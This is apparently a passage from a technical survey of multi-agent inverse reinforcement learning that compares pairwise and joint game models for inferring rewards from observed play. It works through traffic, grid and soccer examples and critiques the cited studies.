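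However, solving the pair games separately does not solve the whole game, because predicting what everyone will do requires one policy per person that works in all of that person's pair games. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) studies games that split exactly into pairs and in which the players' rewards sum to zero. It proves that finding a stationary equilibrium, in which policies do not change over time, is computationally intractable in general under standard assumptions, even with three players who all affect one another. The proof takes a hard two-player game and adds a third player who takes no meaningful action and whose reward brings the total to zero. The result does not cover star-shaped networks, in which every pair includes the same central player.

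Whether the third premise holds depends on which traffic scene the analyst studies. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, built 4,396 games from drone recordings of traffic. Only 1,667 were two-player games, all at one busy intersection. The other games, 2,441 at roundabouts and 288 at crosswalks, allowed for more players. An analyst can always extract pairs from a busy scene, but the 45 pairs among ten cars all come from one event. They contain much less information than 45 separate events would, and the other eight cars may have influenced each pair.

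### When pairs add up exactly

A one-shot game that splits into pairs is called a polymatrix game. Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, write each player's reward as a term for the player's own action plus one term for each other player who matters. With a state added, this becomes

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)$$

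No term involves more than two people, so if $j$ switches actions while $i$ keeps the same action, the effect on $i$ does not depend on what anyone else does.

In a game with several stages, the dynamics have to split as well. Park and colleagues prove that, with more than two players, the long-run values split into pair terms for every possible estimate of future value only if the transition probabilities are a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action. In effect, the action of one randomly drawn player determines the next state at each step. Their example is a fashion trend that moves towards light or dark colours according to the choice of one randomly drawn influencer. They warn that the pair structure "may be fragile" in Markov games. Traffic doesn't satisfy the condition, because all the cars move at once and the next state depends on their combined actions.

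In traffic, the total reward over time can still be a sum of pair terms if every driver commits to a path in advance, because each car's path then depends only on its own driver's actions and each pair term depends only on two paths. Qiu and colleagues' solver treats each plan this way. The total no longer separates into pair terms when drivers react to one another along the way. If B brakes, C may speed up, and that changes A's situation.

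The analyst can't fit the pair games one by one, even when the split is exact. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows why with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or their rival. An attack on player 0 takes 1 point if player 0 is relaxing, and an attack on a rival who is attacking player 0 also takes 1 point. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, nobody gains.

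In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Player 1 has no reason to attack player 0 instead, because player 1 would win a point from player 0 but lose one to player 2. An analyst who studied only players 0 and 1 would see player 1 repeatedly choose not to attack player 0, and would conclude that attacking gains player 1 nothing, when it actually gains 1 point in their two-player game. The conclusion is wrong because player 1 must use the same action in both pair games, and the action that is best overall is not the best in each game.

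Averaging over the missing player corrects this mistake but introduces another. For a polymatrix reward, the average works out as

$$R_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)=r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)+\Big[r_i(s,a_i)+\sum_{k\neq i,j}\mathbb{E}_{a_k\sim\pi_k}\,r_{ik}(s,a_i,a_k)\Big]$$

The bracket depends only on $i$'s own action, but it contains the average effect of everyone outside the pair. In Offense-Defense, it includes the point that player 1 would lose to player 2, so the equilibrium makes sense again. But each of $i$'s pair games now includes the whole of $i$'s own-action term. If a driver gains 1 by getting through an intersection and there are nine other drivers, the sum of the pair rewards counts this gain nine times. Dividing by nine would not correct this, because the bracket also contains the other people's average effects, which differ from pair to pair.

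An analyst can avoid this problem by estimating all of an expert's pair terms together. Ghoshal and Honorio run one regression for each player, which predicts the player's action from everyone else's recorded actions. A penalty on each pair term as a whole removes partners who add little to the prediction. The method does not need to compute an equilibrium, and if each player has few neighbours, the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. They prove that, with enough data, it finds a game whose equilibria are at least approximate equilibria of the true game. It may not identify who affects whom, because different networks can have the same equilibria. They also report that Garg and Jaakkola fitted a polymatrix game to data from the US Supreme Court and recovered the justices' known ideologies. However, estimating the terms together produces one joint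 game with a restricted form of reward instead of a separate game for each pair.

### Two drivers who seem to coordinate

Suppose three drivers reach an intersection. A and B don't conflict with each other, but both cross C's path. A and B each gain 1 by going when C waits and lose 10 by going when C goes. C gains 1 by going when both of the others wait, and loses 10 for each of them who goes when C does. Waiting earns nothing. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either A and B go while C waits, or C goes while A and B wait. Suppose each happens half the time.

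An analyst who leaves C out sees A and B both go in half of the records and both wait in the other half. Their actions always match, so they cannot be choosing independently, which rules out any single Nash or quantal response equilibrium of the A–B game. A correlated equilibrium or a mixture of two Nash equilibria can produce this record. But unless the inferred rewards make the drivers indifferent, both explanations imply that A prefers to go when B goes and to wait when B waits. In fact, neither driver cares what the other does. If C's road closed, the model would predict that A waits whenever B waits, but the real A would go.

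Averaging over C's actions does not help. If C goes half the time regardless of the others, A's average reward for going is −4.5, and A should never go. To explain why A goes half the time, an analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium would have to set A's loss from meeting C to 1 instead of 10. The model would still not explain why A and B always match.

Freezing C, by adding C's action to the state, repairs the model. A and B both go whenever C waits and both wait whenever C goes, so no correlation between them remains once C's action is known, and a reward that depends only on C's action fits A's behaviour. The record doesn't prove that B is irrelevant to A, however, because B goes exactly when C waits. To separate B's influence from C's, the analyst would need a few exceptions, such as B stalling at an empty intersection while A goes ahead.

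The two pairs that do conflict also cause a problem. The analyst infers A's rewards correctly from the A–C game, which leaves out B. But B goes whenever A does, so C would lose 20 by going against A, and the analyst would attribute the whole loss to A. The same happens in the B–C game, so adding the two pair rewards gives a loss of 40, twice the true figure.

Most of these errors come from fitting the pairs separately, since the rewards themselves are almost exactly sums of pair terms. A's and B's rewards are exact sums. C's differs from an exact sum only when all three go, where the sum would be −21 and the true reward is −20.

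### A bridge that carries two cars

In other games the rewards themselves don't split. Suppose A, B and C each decide whether to cross a bridge that can carry two cars. Crossing pays 1, or −10 if all three cross, and staying behind pays nothing. If B stays, A gets 1 for crossing whatever C does. If B crosses, A's average reward depends on how likely C is to cross:

| Chance that C crosses | A's average reward for crossing with B | Apparent cost to A of B's crossing |
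|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20% | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | −10 | 11 |

The apparent cost is 11 times the chance that C crosses. When this chance is below about 9%, crossing is A's best choice whatever B does, and the A–B game contains no conflict. Above that, the game is Chicken. If an analyst estimated the A–B game while C rarely used the bridge, the result would be wrong for a period when C used it often, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

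Estimating all the pair terms together does not remove the difficulty. In a sum of pair terms, B's crossing must lower A's reward by the same amount whether or not C crosses, but the true reduction is 0 if C stays behind and 11 if C crosses. Such a sum can still reproduce ordinary behaviour. Suppose the analyst infers a reward of 1.5 for crossing, minus 1 for each other car that crosses. This correctly predicts that A crosses if at most one other car does and stays behind if both do. The model goes wrong when A is unsure what the others will do. If B is certain to cross and C has a 20% chance of crossing, A's average reward for crossing is 0.3 under the inferred model but −1.2 under the true one, so the model wrongly predicts that A crosses.

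Holding C's action fixed would give the correct penalty for B's crossing in each case, 0 or 11. But A's reward in the A–B game would then depend on three people's actions, so it would effectively be a joint reward.

MacQueen and Wright found a similar pattern in card games. In Bad Card, the player with a bad card wins the pot only if both opponents fold. No sum of pair terms can produce that payoff, for the same reason as on the bridge. If the players never make the mistake of folding good cards, the rest of the game does split into pairs. A three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, also came very close to splitting near the strategies found by a learning algorithm. The largest payoff error averaged 0.009 across 30 runs. A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, was much further from splitting. MacQueen and Wright write that most games do not split exactly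 into constant-sum pair games, but the poker result suggests that a pair model may describe skilled play well even when it doesn't describe the whole game. A good fit to skilled play is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the players did something unusual.

### Two simulated cars

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) shows what an analyst can recover when there really are only two players, each choosing between two actions, such as going and waiting.

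Their first method, CE-ML, assumes a correlated equilibrium. In games like Chicken, the set of correlated equilibria is a shape with five corners. The corners' positions depend on one number per player, which measures how much the player's choice matters when the other player takes the first action, relative to when the other takes the second. CE-ML searches for the reward weights and the mixture of corners that make the recorded actions most likely.

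The second method, LBR-ML, assumes that each player responds to the other's last action and chooses better responses more often. In quantal response equilibrium, each player instead responds to what they expect the other to do. LBR-ML fits the reward weights and each player's precision to the long-run frequencies of this response process. According to the formula for those frequencies, the two players' actions in any one round are independent in the long run, so the method cannot reproduce the correlation that a traffic light creates.

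Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared both with an earlier method, inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE), which looks for rewards that make the observed frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium. They tested the methods on a version of Chicken and on an intersection without signals in the traffic simulator SUMO. The traffic rewards depended on each car's time to reach the crossing point and on the difference between the two arrival times.

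| Test | Observations | ICE | CE-ML | LBR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: average error in the weights | 2,000 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Traffic rewards: average error in the weights | 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Traffic with private signals: actions predicted correctly | 500 | 41.8% | 86.4% | not reported |
| Traffic without signals: actions predicted correctly | 500 | not reported | not reported | 72.6% |

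In Chicken, CE-ML and ICE barely beat a simple guess with 500 observations. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an average error of 0.15. Both methods had an error of 0.133. CE-ML improved with more data, while LBR-ML's error rose to 0.433 at 1,000 observations before falling again. In the traffic test, setting every weight to zero would give an error of 0.125. By that standard, ICE learned very little and CE-ML learned a lot.

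In the first three tests, however, the players' actions came from a correlated equilibrium, as CE-ML assumes. The results show that CE-ML estimates rewards well when its assumption is true, but they are not evidence that drivers behave this way. In the fourth test, the simulated drivers acted without a coordinating signal. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues say that CE-ML and ICE no longer matched the behaviour well, but give an accuracy figure only for LBR-ML.

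They leave traffic with more than two vehicles to future work, and the three-driver intersection shows why the results may not carry over. CE-ML could fit the A–B record perfectly by splitting its weight equally between the corner where both go and the corner where both wait. Any rewards that favour matching, however strongly or weakly, would allow this fit, but the inferred motive would be wrong.

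### Safety and progress in real traffic

Sarkar and colleagues studied how real drivers trade safety against progress. They gave each outcome a safety score and a progress score, both between −1 and 1, and considered two ways a driver might combine them. The first is a weighted average. The second is satisficing, where the driver judges an outcome by its progress if it is safe enough and by its safety if it is not. For each game, they looked for a weight or a safety threshold that would make the driver's recorded action optimal.

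One of their examples has a driver waiting to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the driver's safety weight is $w$ and the progress weight is $1-w$, waiting is the best response when

$$0.5w+0.1(1-w)\;\ge\;-0.9w+(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ is at least about 0.39. One decision to wait therefore leaves most of the range open.

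Sarkar and colleagues also tried models in which drivers don't reason about each other. A maxmax driver judges each action by its best possible outcome, and a maxmin driver by its worst. The table shows the share of games in which the researchers found a weight or threshold that explained the driver's choice.

| | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, any model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
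| Satisficing, Nash | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Satisficing, maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Satisficing, maxmin | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

The weighted average explained every choice under every model of reasoning, so it cannot distinguish between the models. Because going usually scores better on progress and waiting on safety, an analyst who may choose a new weight for each game can justify either action. Satisficing is a more demanding test because it can fail to explain a choice.

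The estimated safety weights clustered near the two ends of the scale, and Sarkar and colleagues take this to mean that drivers mostly attend to one goal at a time. Their method probably causes part of this clustering, because when several weights would explain a choice, it selects the one that makes the chosen action look best. In the right-turn example, it selects a safety weight of 1, although 0.4 would explain the driver's choice just as well.

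The estimates also changed with speed. The weights differed significantly in 72% of comparisons between speed groups, and the safety thresholds differed significantly in 42%. Where the estimates differed, faster drivers appeared to care less about safety. They may have different priorities, or the safety and progress scores may leave out something that varies with speed. Either way, weights estimated at one speed may not apply to drivers at another.

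Sarkar and colleagues then trained a model to predict the weight or threshold from the driver's speed, task and surroundings. On held-out games, the predicted values gave more accurate forecasts than fixed equal weights under every solution concept they used. Weighted averages worked better at the intersection and the roundabout, and satisficing worked better at the crosswalk, where drivers tend to be more cautious.

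Only the intersection games used a two-player model. At the roundabout and the crosswalk, Sarkar and colleagues put the driver in one game with the other road users and did not refit those scenes as separate two-player games. With satisficing, Nash reasoning explained far more choices at the roundabout than at the intersection, but the two sites differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the larger games.

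## One general-sum stochastic game for all the experts

In a joint model, each expert's reward can depend on every expert's actions, so the model can represent effects that no sum of pair terms can. At the two-car bridge, suppose A, B and C take turns staying behind. On A's turn, B and C both cross, so if the pattern is a correlated equilibrium, A must get at least as much from staying as from crossing third. This is correct, since A gets 0 for staying and −10 for crossing third, and the analyst doesn't have to split the penalty into a term for B and a term for C. But the inequality doesn't determine how large the penalty is. A joint reward has many entries that are as loosely constrained as this one, so joint methods depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the experts' interests and guesses about their rewards.

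### A central controller

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid game theory by assuming that a central controller chooses everyone's actions to maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. The group behaves like one decision-maker whose actions are joint actions, and inequalities much like Ng and Russell's apply to the weighted sum. These inequalities don't identify each expert's reward, because moving reward from one expert to another can leave the sum unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues also assume equal weights, because estimating weights and rewards together would make the problem much harder.

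Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated traffic signals. Each signal had 81 possible states, so the four together had about 43 million, too many for one program. They therefore solved a separate program for each signal, which makes the experiment closer to one single-agent problem per expert than to a joint model.

A controller trained on the inferred rewards kept the number of waiting vehicles nearly constant, while under the experts' policies it rose sharply. This shows only that the inferred rewards were useful for controlling traffic. The experts followed hand-written rules, such as giving a busy direction the green light, so there was no true reward to compare with the inferred ones. The results therefore don't support the claim by Natarajan and colleagues that their experiments "conclusively prove" that the learner finds the correct reward function.

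### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the analyst has only one reward function to infer. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that both players follow minimax policies, which give each player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. Every zero-sum game has a single value. The first player can guarantee this value, and the second can prevent the first from getting more.

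The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards that describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing any play. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed policies under each possible reward. If each reward has exactly one pair of minimax policies, the likelihood is 1 when that pair is the observed one and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the reward with the highest prior probability among those that fit the observed policies.

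A game with a unique value can still have several minimax policies. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy is minimax. Lin, Beling and Cogill therefore assume that each reward of interest has unique minimax policies. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead models zero-sum players as noisy, using quantal response equilibrium.

General-sum games don't have a single value. In Chicken, one equilibrium gives the first driver 1 and the second −1, and another gives the reverse. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds that the set of Nash equilibria is generally not convex, so a blend of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. If each Chicken driver averages their policies across the two equilibria, both go straight half the time, and each would do better to swerve.

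The analyst then needs a rule for how players choose among equilibria before writing down a likelihood, and the rule affects the inferred reward. Suppose the analyst observes the first driver going and the second swerving, and assumes that players pick an equilibrium at random. Chicken has three equilibria, so the likelihood is 1/3. If the first driver instead preferred to go whatever the second did, and the second still preferred swerving to crashing, the game would have only one equilibrium and the likelihood would be 1. The selection rule alone would make the analyst favour the second explanation by three to one.

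### From observed play to linear inequalities

In their general-sum paper, Lin and colleagues start from inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. They assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the experts' joint policy $\pi$ in every state. The derivation is for two players, but the Nash inequalities take the same form for any number.

The column vector $r_i$ lists player $i$'s unknown rewards $R_i(s,a)$, with an entry for each combination of state and joint action. The player's average reward in each state is the sum of that state's entries, weighted by the known probabilities of the joint actions. If the matrix $B_\pi$ contains those probabilities, the average rewards are $B_\pi r_i$.

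The value of a state is the average reward there plus the discounted value of what follows. With $G_\pi$ as the matrix of transition probabilities under the joint policy,

$$V_i=B_\pi r_i+\gamma G_\pi V_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_i=(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi r_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the long-run value of a joint action gives

$$Q_i=r_i+\gamma P V_i=D_\pi r_i,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi$$

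The analyst can calculate $D_\pi$ without knowing the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding two reward functions adds their values.

Finally, let $B_{\pi\mid a_i}$ be the version of $B_\pi$ in which player $i$ always takes action $a_i$ and the others keep to their policies. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every player $i$ and action $a_i$,

$$(B_\pi-B_{\pi\mid a_i})\,D_\pi\,r_i\;\ge\;0$$

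These are the constraints from the linear program for one expert, written in matrix form for every player. The conditions for correlated equilibrium are linear in the rewards for the same reason.

The inequalities usually allow many different reward functions. The first of Lin and colleagues' grid games has 72 states and two agents with four moves each, so each agent has 1,152 unknown rewards and at most 288 inequalities to constrain them.

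The conditions are linear only because the analyst treats the joint policy as known. *Computational Rationalization* (2011), by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, also estimates behaviour, in one-shot games. In their direct form, its conditions contain products of unknown rewards and unknown probabilities, which make the problem non-convex and hard to solve. The paper avoids this by using an equivalent set of conditions that don't contain the unknown rewards.

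Treating an estimated policy as exact can also cause large errors when players randomise. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken with a crash cost of 10, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. But 100 observations could easily give a frequency of 7% or 13%, and the inferred cost would then be about 14 or 8. Lin, Beling and Cogill acknowledge that a mixed strategy can't be determined exactly from a finite record. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues make the related criticism that ICE doesn't model the distribution that produced the observed frequencies.

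### Five solution concepts

Lin and colleagues consider five ways two experts might behave. For games with several states, they require the same condition to hold in every state, using the long-run values $Q_i$ in place of immediate rewards.

In a utilitarian cooperative strategy, the players maximise the sum of their rewards, even if that leaves one of them worse off. Lin and colleagues give the example of a basketball team that tries to score as many points as possible, regardless of who scores them.

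An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can hurt the other by changing actions. It suits competitors whose interests conflict but aren't exact opposites, such as two power companies in one local market. A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that gives every player their highest possible reward in the game. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters reach a coordination equilibrium by hunting a stag together, which gets them 2 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

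The utilitarian correlated equilibrium is the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward across players, and the utilitarian Nash equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium with the highest total. Players still act in their own interest, but somehow settle on the equilibrium that is best for the group.

A single round of Chicken shows how the conditions differ. Suppose the record shows driver 1 going and driver 2 swerving, and write $R_i(\text{go},\text{swerve})$ for driver $i$'s reward, with driver 1's action first. With only one state, the future is the same whatever the drivers do, so the discounted terms cancel. Nash equilibrium then requires

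$$R_1(\text{go},\text{swerve})\ge R_1(\text{swerve},\text{swerve}),\qquad R_2(\text{go},\text{swerve})\ge R_2(\text{go},\text{go})$$

The game has eight unknown rewards, four for each driver, and these inequalities involve only four of them. Driver 1's loss in a crash is not one of the four, so the inequalities don't constrain it. The table gives the condition for each concept and whether it holds under the true payoffs.

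| Concept | Condition on the rewards | True in Chicken? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The drivers' total is at least as high as in the other three outcomes | Yes, but tied |
| Adversarial | Nash, plus: driver 1 would not lose if driver 2 went, and driver 2 would not lose if driver 1 swerved | No, driver 1 would fall from 1 to −10 |
| Coordination | Each driver gets their own highest reward | No, driver 2 gets −1 and could get 1 |
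| Utilitarian correlated | Correlated equilibrium, plus the highest total of any | Yes, but tied |
| Utilitarian Nash | Nash, plus the highest total of any | Yes, but tied |

The same record thus supports quite different conclusions. An analyst who assumed coordination would infer that driver 2 likes yielding more than anything else.

### Are the equilibria unique?

Lin and colleagues write that it is "easy to show" that the three utilitarian concepts always exist and are unique. Chicken is a counterexample to uniqueness. The total reward is 0 when either driver goes alone, 0 when both swerve, and −20 when they crash, so three outcomes tie as cooperative strategies. Two Nash equilibria tie at a total of 0, above the mixed equilibrium's −0.2. There are infinitely many utilitarian correlated equilibria, because a traffic light gives a total of 0 however it divides the green time between the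 drivers.

The highest total reward is unique, but the drivers can reach it by behaving in different ways, which can divide the reward between them differently. Such ties arise naturally when experts are interchangeable, as drivers arriving from two similar roads often are, although a slightly larger reward for one driver would break the tie.

Adversarial and coordination equilibria don't always exist, but if a one-stage game has several of the same type, each player gets the same reward in all of them. The players' behaviour can still differ from one equilibrium to another. For example, if two drivers each get 1 for keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, "both left" and "both right" are coordination equilibria.

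Ties matter because Lin and colleagues reuse the zero-sum likelihood for the cooperative, adversarial and coordination concepts. In the road example, this likelihood would assign probability 1 to both people driving on the left and probability 1 to both driving on the right, which can't be correct. The inequalities remain valid, so the method still finds rewards that fit the observed play. But an analyst can't treat the result as the most probable reward without a rule for choosing between tied equilibria. The analyst also can't use the inferred rewards to predict which side people will drive on.

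### Choosing among the rewards that fit

For the cooperative, adversarial and coordination concepts, linear inequalities express the whole condition, because each compares the observed play with definite alternatives. The analyst then looks for the rewards closest to a prior guess:

$$\min_{r_1,r_2}\;\tfrac12\sum_i (r_i-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(r_i-\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to the inequalities}$$

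The column $\mu_i$ is the guess at player $i$'s rewards. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how uncertain each entry is and which entries should rise and fall together. The problem is a quadratic program because its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear, so standard software can solve it.

If the guess already satisfies the inequalities, the program returns it unchanged. Suppose instead that the analyst assumes cooperation in Chicken and guesses that each driver gets 1 when both swerve and 0 otherwise. The record of driver 1 going and driver 2 swerving contradicts this. If all entries are equally uncertain and vary independently, the program changes the guess just enough to create a tie, giving each driver 0.5 for the observed outcome and 0.5 for both swerving. The inequalities concern only the drivers' total, so the equal split between them comes from the prior.

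The two utilitarian equilibria need a different approach. If the rewards are known, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. In the inverse problem, the set of competing equilibria changes with the unknown rewards, and Lin and colleagues know of no linear condition that singles out the best one. They keep the equilibrium inequalities and add an objective that favours a high total:

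$$\max_{r_1,r_2,y}\;\sum_s\Big[V^{\pi}(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big)\Big]-\beta\big(\lVert r_1\rVert_1+\lVert r_2\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the players' combined value, and $y(s)$ is the highest combined value they could reach by changing their joint action once and then returning to $\pi$. The objective therefore favours rewards under which the observed play has a high combined value and the players could improve on it only a little by cooperating. The last term favours rewards that are mostly zero. The analyst chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The objective is linear apart from absolute values, which linear programming can handle. Like the program that treats experts one at a time, this program needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

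Lin and colleagues support the objective with a theorem about how far equilibria fall short of full cooperation. The theorem compares equilibria under the same rewards. Because the program instead compares possible rewards for the observed policy, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the observed play has the highest total reward of any equilibrium under the rewards the program returns.

The objective can also produce misleading rewards. Suppose that, for the Chicken record, the analyst limits each reward to between −1 and 1 and sets a small penalty on nonzero rewards. The program then gives both drivers 1 for the observed outcome and 0 for everything else. Driver 2, who really loses 1 by yielding, appears to enjoy it as much as driver 1 enjoys going first, because the program is built on the assumption that whatever the experts did was good for both of them.

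### The grid games

Lin and colleagues tested four of the concepts on two small grids. Two agents moved at the same time, and each got a reward of 1 for reaching home, which ended the game. If they tried to enter the same square, they usually bounced back. The agents had separate homes in the first game and a shared home in the second, where two barriers blocked half of all attempts to pass. For the coordination test, the agents earned the reward only if they got home together.

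A learning algorithm found joint policies for each solution concept, and the analyst received those policies in full. The comparison included a single-agent method, which treated one agent as part of the environment, and the expert-by-expert linear program based on the work of Reddy and colleagues. The table gives the error in the inferred rewards for the first grid, with the rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

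| Observed play | Joint method | Single-agent | Expert by expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian Nash | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

The second grid gave a similar pattern. The last row suggests an explanation for these strong results other than the joint modeling itself. When the agents play a Nash equilibrium, the joint method and the expert-by-expert method impose the same inequalities on the rewards, so both could return the same rewards if they use the same limit on size. They differ only in how they choose among those rewards. The expert-by-expert method favors a wide margin between the observed action and the next best, while the joint method favors a high total.

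The high-total objective suits these games because the true rewards are zero except for a positive reward at home, where both agents are trying to go. No agent on the grids accepts a loss to avoid a worse one, as Driver 2 does in Chicken. The expert-by-expert method's error is about the same whether the agents cooperate or play a Nash equilibrium, as the method assumes. This suggests that most of the error comes from the method's selection rule rather than from ignoring the joint structure of the game.

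For cooperative play, Lin and colleagues also had agents use the inferred rewards to choose policies and then play alongside the original partner. In the first grid, the mean squared shortfall in total value was 0.099 with the joint method's rewards, 0.223 with the single-agent rewards and 0.197 with the expert-by-expert rewards. The joint method's shortfall was therefore about half that of the other methods, whereas its error in the inferred rewards had been about 40 to 70 times smaller. In the second grid, its shortfall was close to zero.

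Lin and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why their results were so good. The agents always moved in the direction they chose, and the observed policies were exactly the equilibria that the method assumed. The researchers also supplied strong prior information and tuned the weights in the objective against the true reward, which an analyst studying real people would not have.

They also tested the utilitarian Nash method with part of the policy missing, replacing the agents' behaviour in some of the first grid's 72 states with random moves. The error rose from 0 to 0.052 with one missing state and to 0.116 with ten, which is slightly worse than the expert-by-expert method's error with the complete policy. Random moves are a crude substitute, and a better estimate of the missing behaviour might raise the error less. Still, records of human behaviour usually leave far more than one state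 in 72 unobserved.

Every game in these tests had two players, so the results don't compare joint models with pairwise ones. The inequalities extend easily to more players, although the number of joint actions grows quickly. Lin and colleagues say that extending the methods would be straightforward because the equilibria are still unique if they exist, but this argument fails in the same way as it does for two drivers.

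### The soccer game

Lin and colleagues tested the adversarial concept on the version of two-player soccer where players can shoot as well as carry the ball. The simulated players followed minimax policies in a zero-sum game. The analyst didn't know the game was zero-sum and assumed an adversarial equilibrium. This assumption was also correct, because minimax play in a zero-sum game is always an adversarial equilibrium.

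The researchers varied two parts of the prior. The first was the analyst's guess about the rewards. The weak guess was only that having the ball is good. The medium guess added that shooting is good and that the goal is somewhere along the correct edge of the field, and the strong guess identified the goal squares. The second part was whether the analyst knew that a shot's value depends only on where the shooter stands and that all other actions in a given state are worth the same. An analyst without this structural knowledge treated every reward as independent.

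An agent using the inferred rewards then played 5,000 rounds against each of several opponents. The table gives the agent's win and loss percentages when a collision changed possession 40% of the time. The remaining rounds had no winner.

| Prior guess | Structure known? | Against true rewards | Against zero-sum method | Against expert by expert | Against single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 0 / 32.44 | 0 / 2.40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
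| Medium | No | 4.60 / 30.12 | 0 / 0 | 6.04 / 0 | 5.52 / 0 |
| Strong | No | 14.90 / 30.52 | 11.24 / 10.60 | 13.98 / 0 | 14.20 / 0 |
| Weak | Yes | 20.40 / 25.46 | 22.76 / 28.94 | 27.10 / 0 | 25.10 / 0 |
| Medium | Yes | 24.86 / 24.94 | 24.86 / 25.12 | 25.28 / 0 | 28.50 / 10.12 |
| Strong | Yes | 25.26 / 24.80 | 25.28 / 25.06 | 24.90 / 0 | 25.80 / 0 |

The agent did as well as an opponent that knew the true rewards when it had the strongest prior, but never won a round with the weakest. Adding structural knowledge helped more than improving the guess. With a weak guess, structural knowledge raised the agent's wins from 0% to 20%, while a strong guess without structural knowledge raised them only to 15%.

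The earlier zero-sum study found the same thing. An agent using rewards from the weakest prior lost every decided round against an opponent with the true rewards, while an agent moving at random won about 23% of them. Adding structural knowledge brought the first agent level with its opponent. Structure probably helps because it lets the analyst reuse evidence. If a shot's value depends only on the shooter's square, a shot from that square gives information about every state in which the shooter stands there.

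Even good structural knowledge can't replace missing evidence. Lin, Beling and Cogill recovered the players' shooting ability less accurately when collisions seldom changed possession. If possession changes in only 20% of collisions, a player can carry the ball to the goal with a probability of at least 41%, so the player never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 30% of the time or less. The record then contains little evidence about how often those shots would succeed.

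The adversarial method did about as well as the zero-sum method when it had structural knowledge and at least a medium prior guess, even though it assumed less about the game. This is useful because few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum. The expert-by-expert method never won a round, but that comparison is less fair because the method cannot use a prior guess, which its opponent had.

The single-agent method also did badly, even though it does use a prior of this kind. This is the study's best evidence that the joint inequalities contribute something beyond the prior. The adversarial concept requires that a player's change of action never hurt the opponent, so each player's behaviour is evidence about both players' rewards. This keeps some of the link between the players that helped the zero-sum method in the earlier soccer comparison.

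None of the opponents played from the prior guess alone. With the strongest prior, the analyst already knew which squares were the goals and what the value of a shot depended on, so an agent using only that prior might also have played well.

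## Joint models of noisy players, from simulations to real crowds

The joint methods of Lin and colleagues rely on complete policies, known transition probabilities and exact equilibrium play, which recordings of people rarely provide. A pedestrian, for example, chooses from a continuous range of speeds and directions, sometimes misjudges a gap, and visits only a few of the possible states. Later joint methods treat the experts as noisy players, who can make mistakes, and handle unknown dynamics and continuous actions in various ways.

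### Maximum-entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 for a single expert who usually, but not always, does what is best. When actions have predictable results, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\exp\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward's parameters, and $Z_\theta$ sums the exponential over every possible trajectory so that the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose reward is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. The analyst looks for the parameters that make the recorded trajectories most likely.

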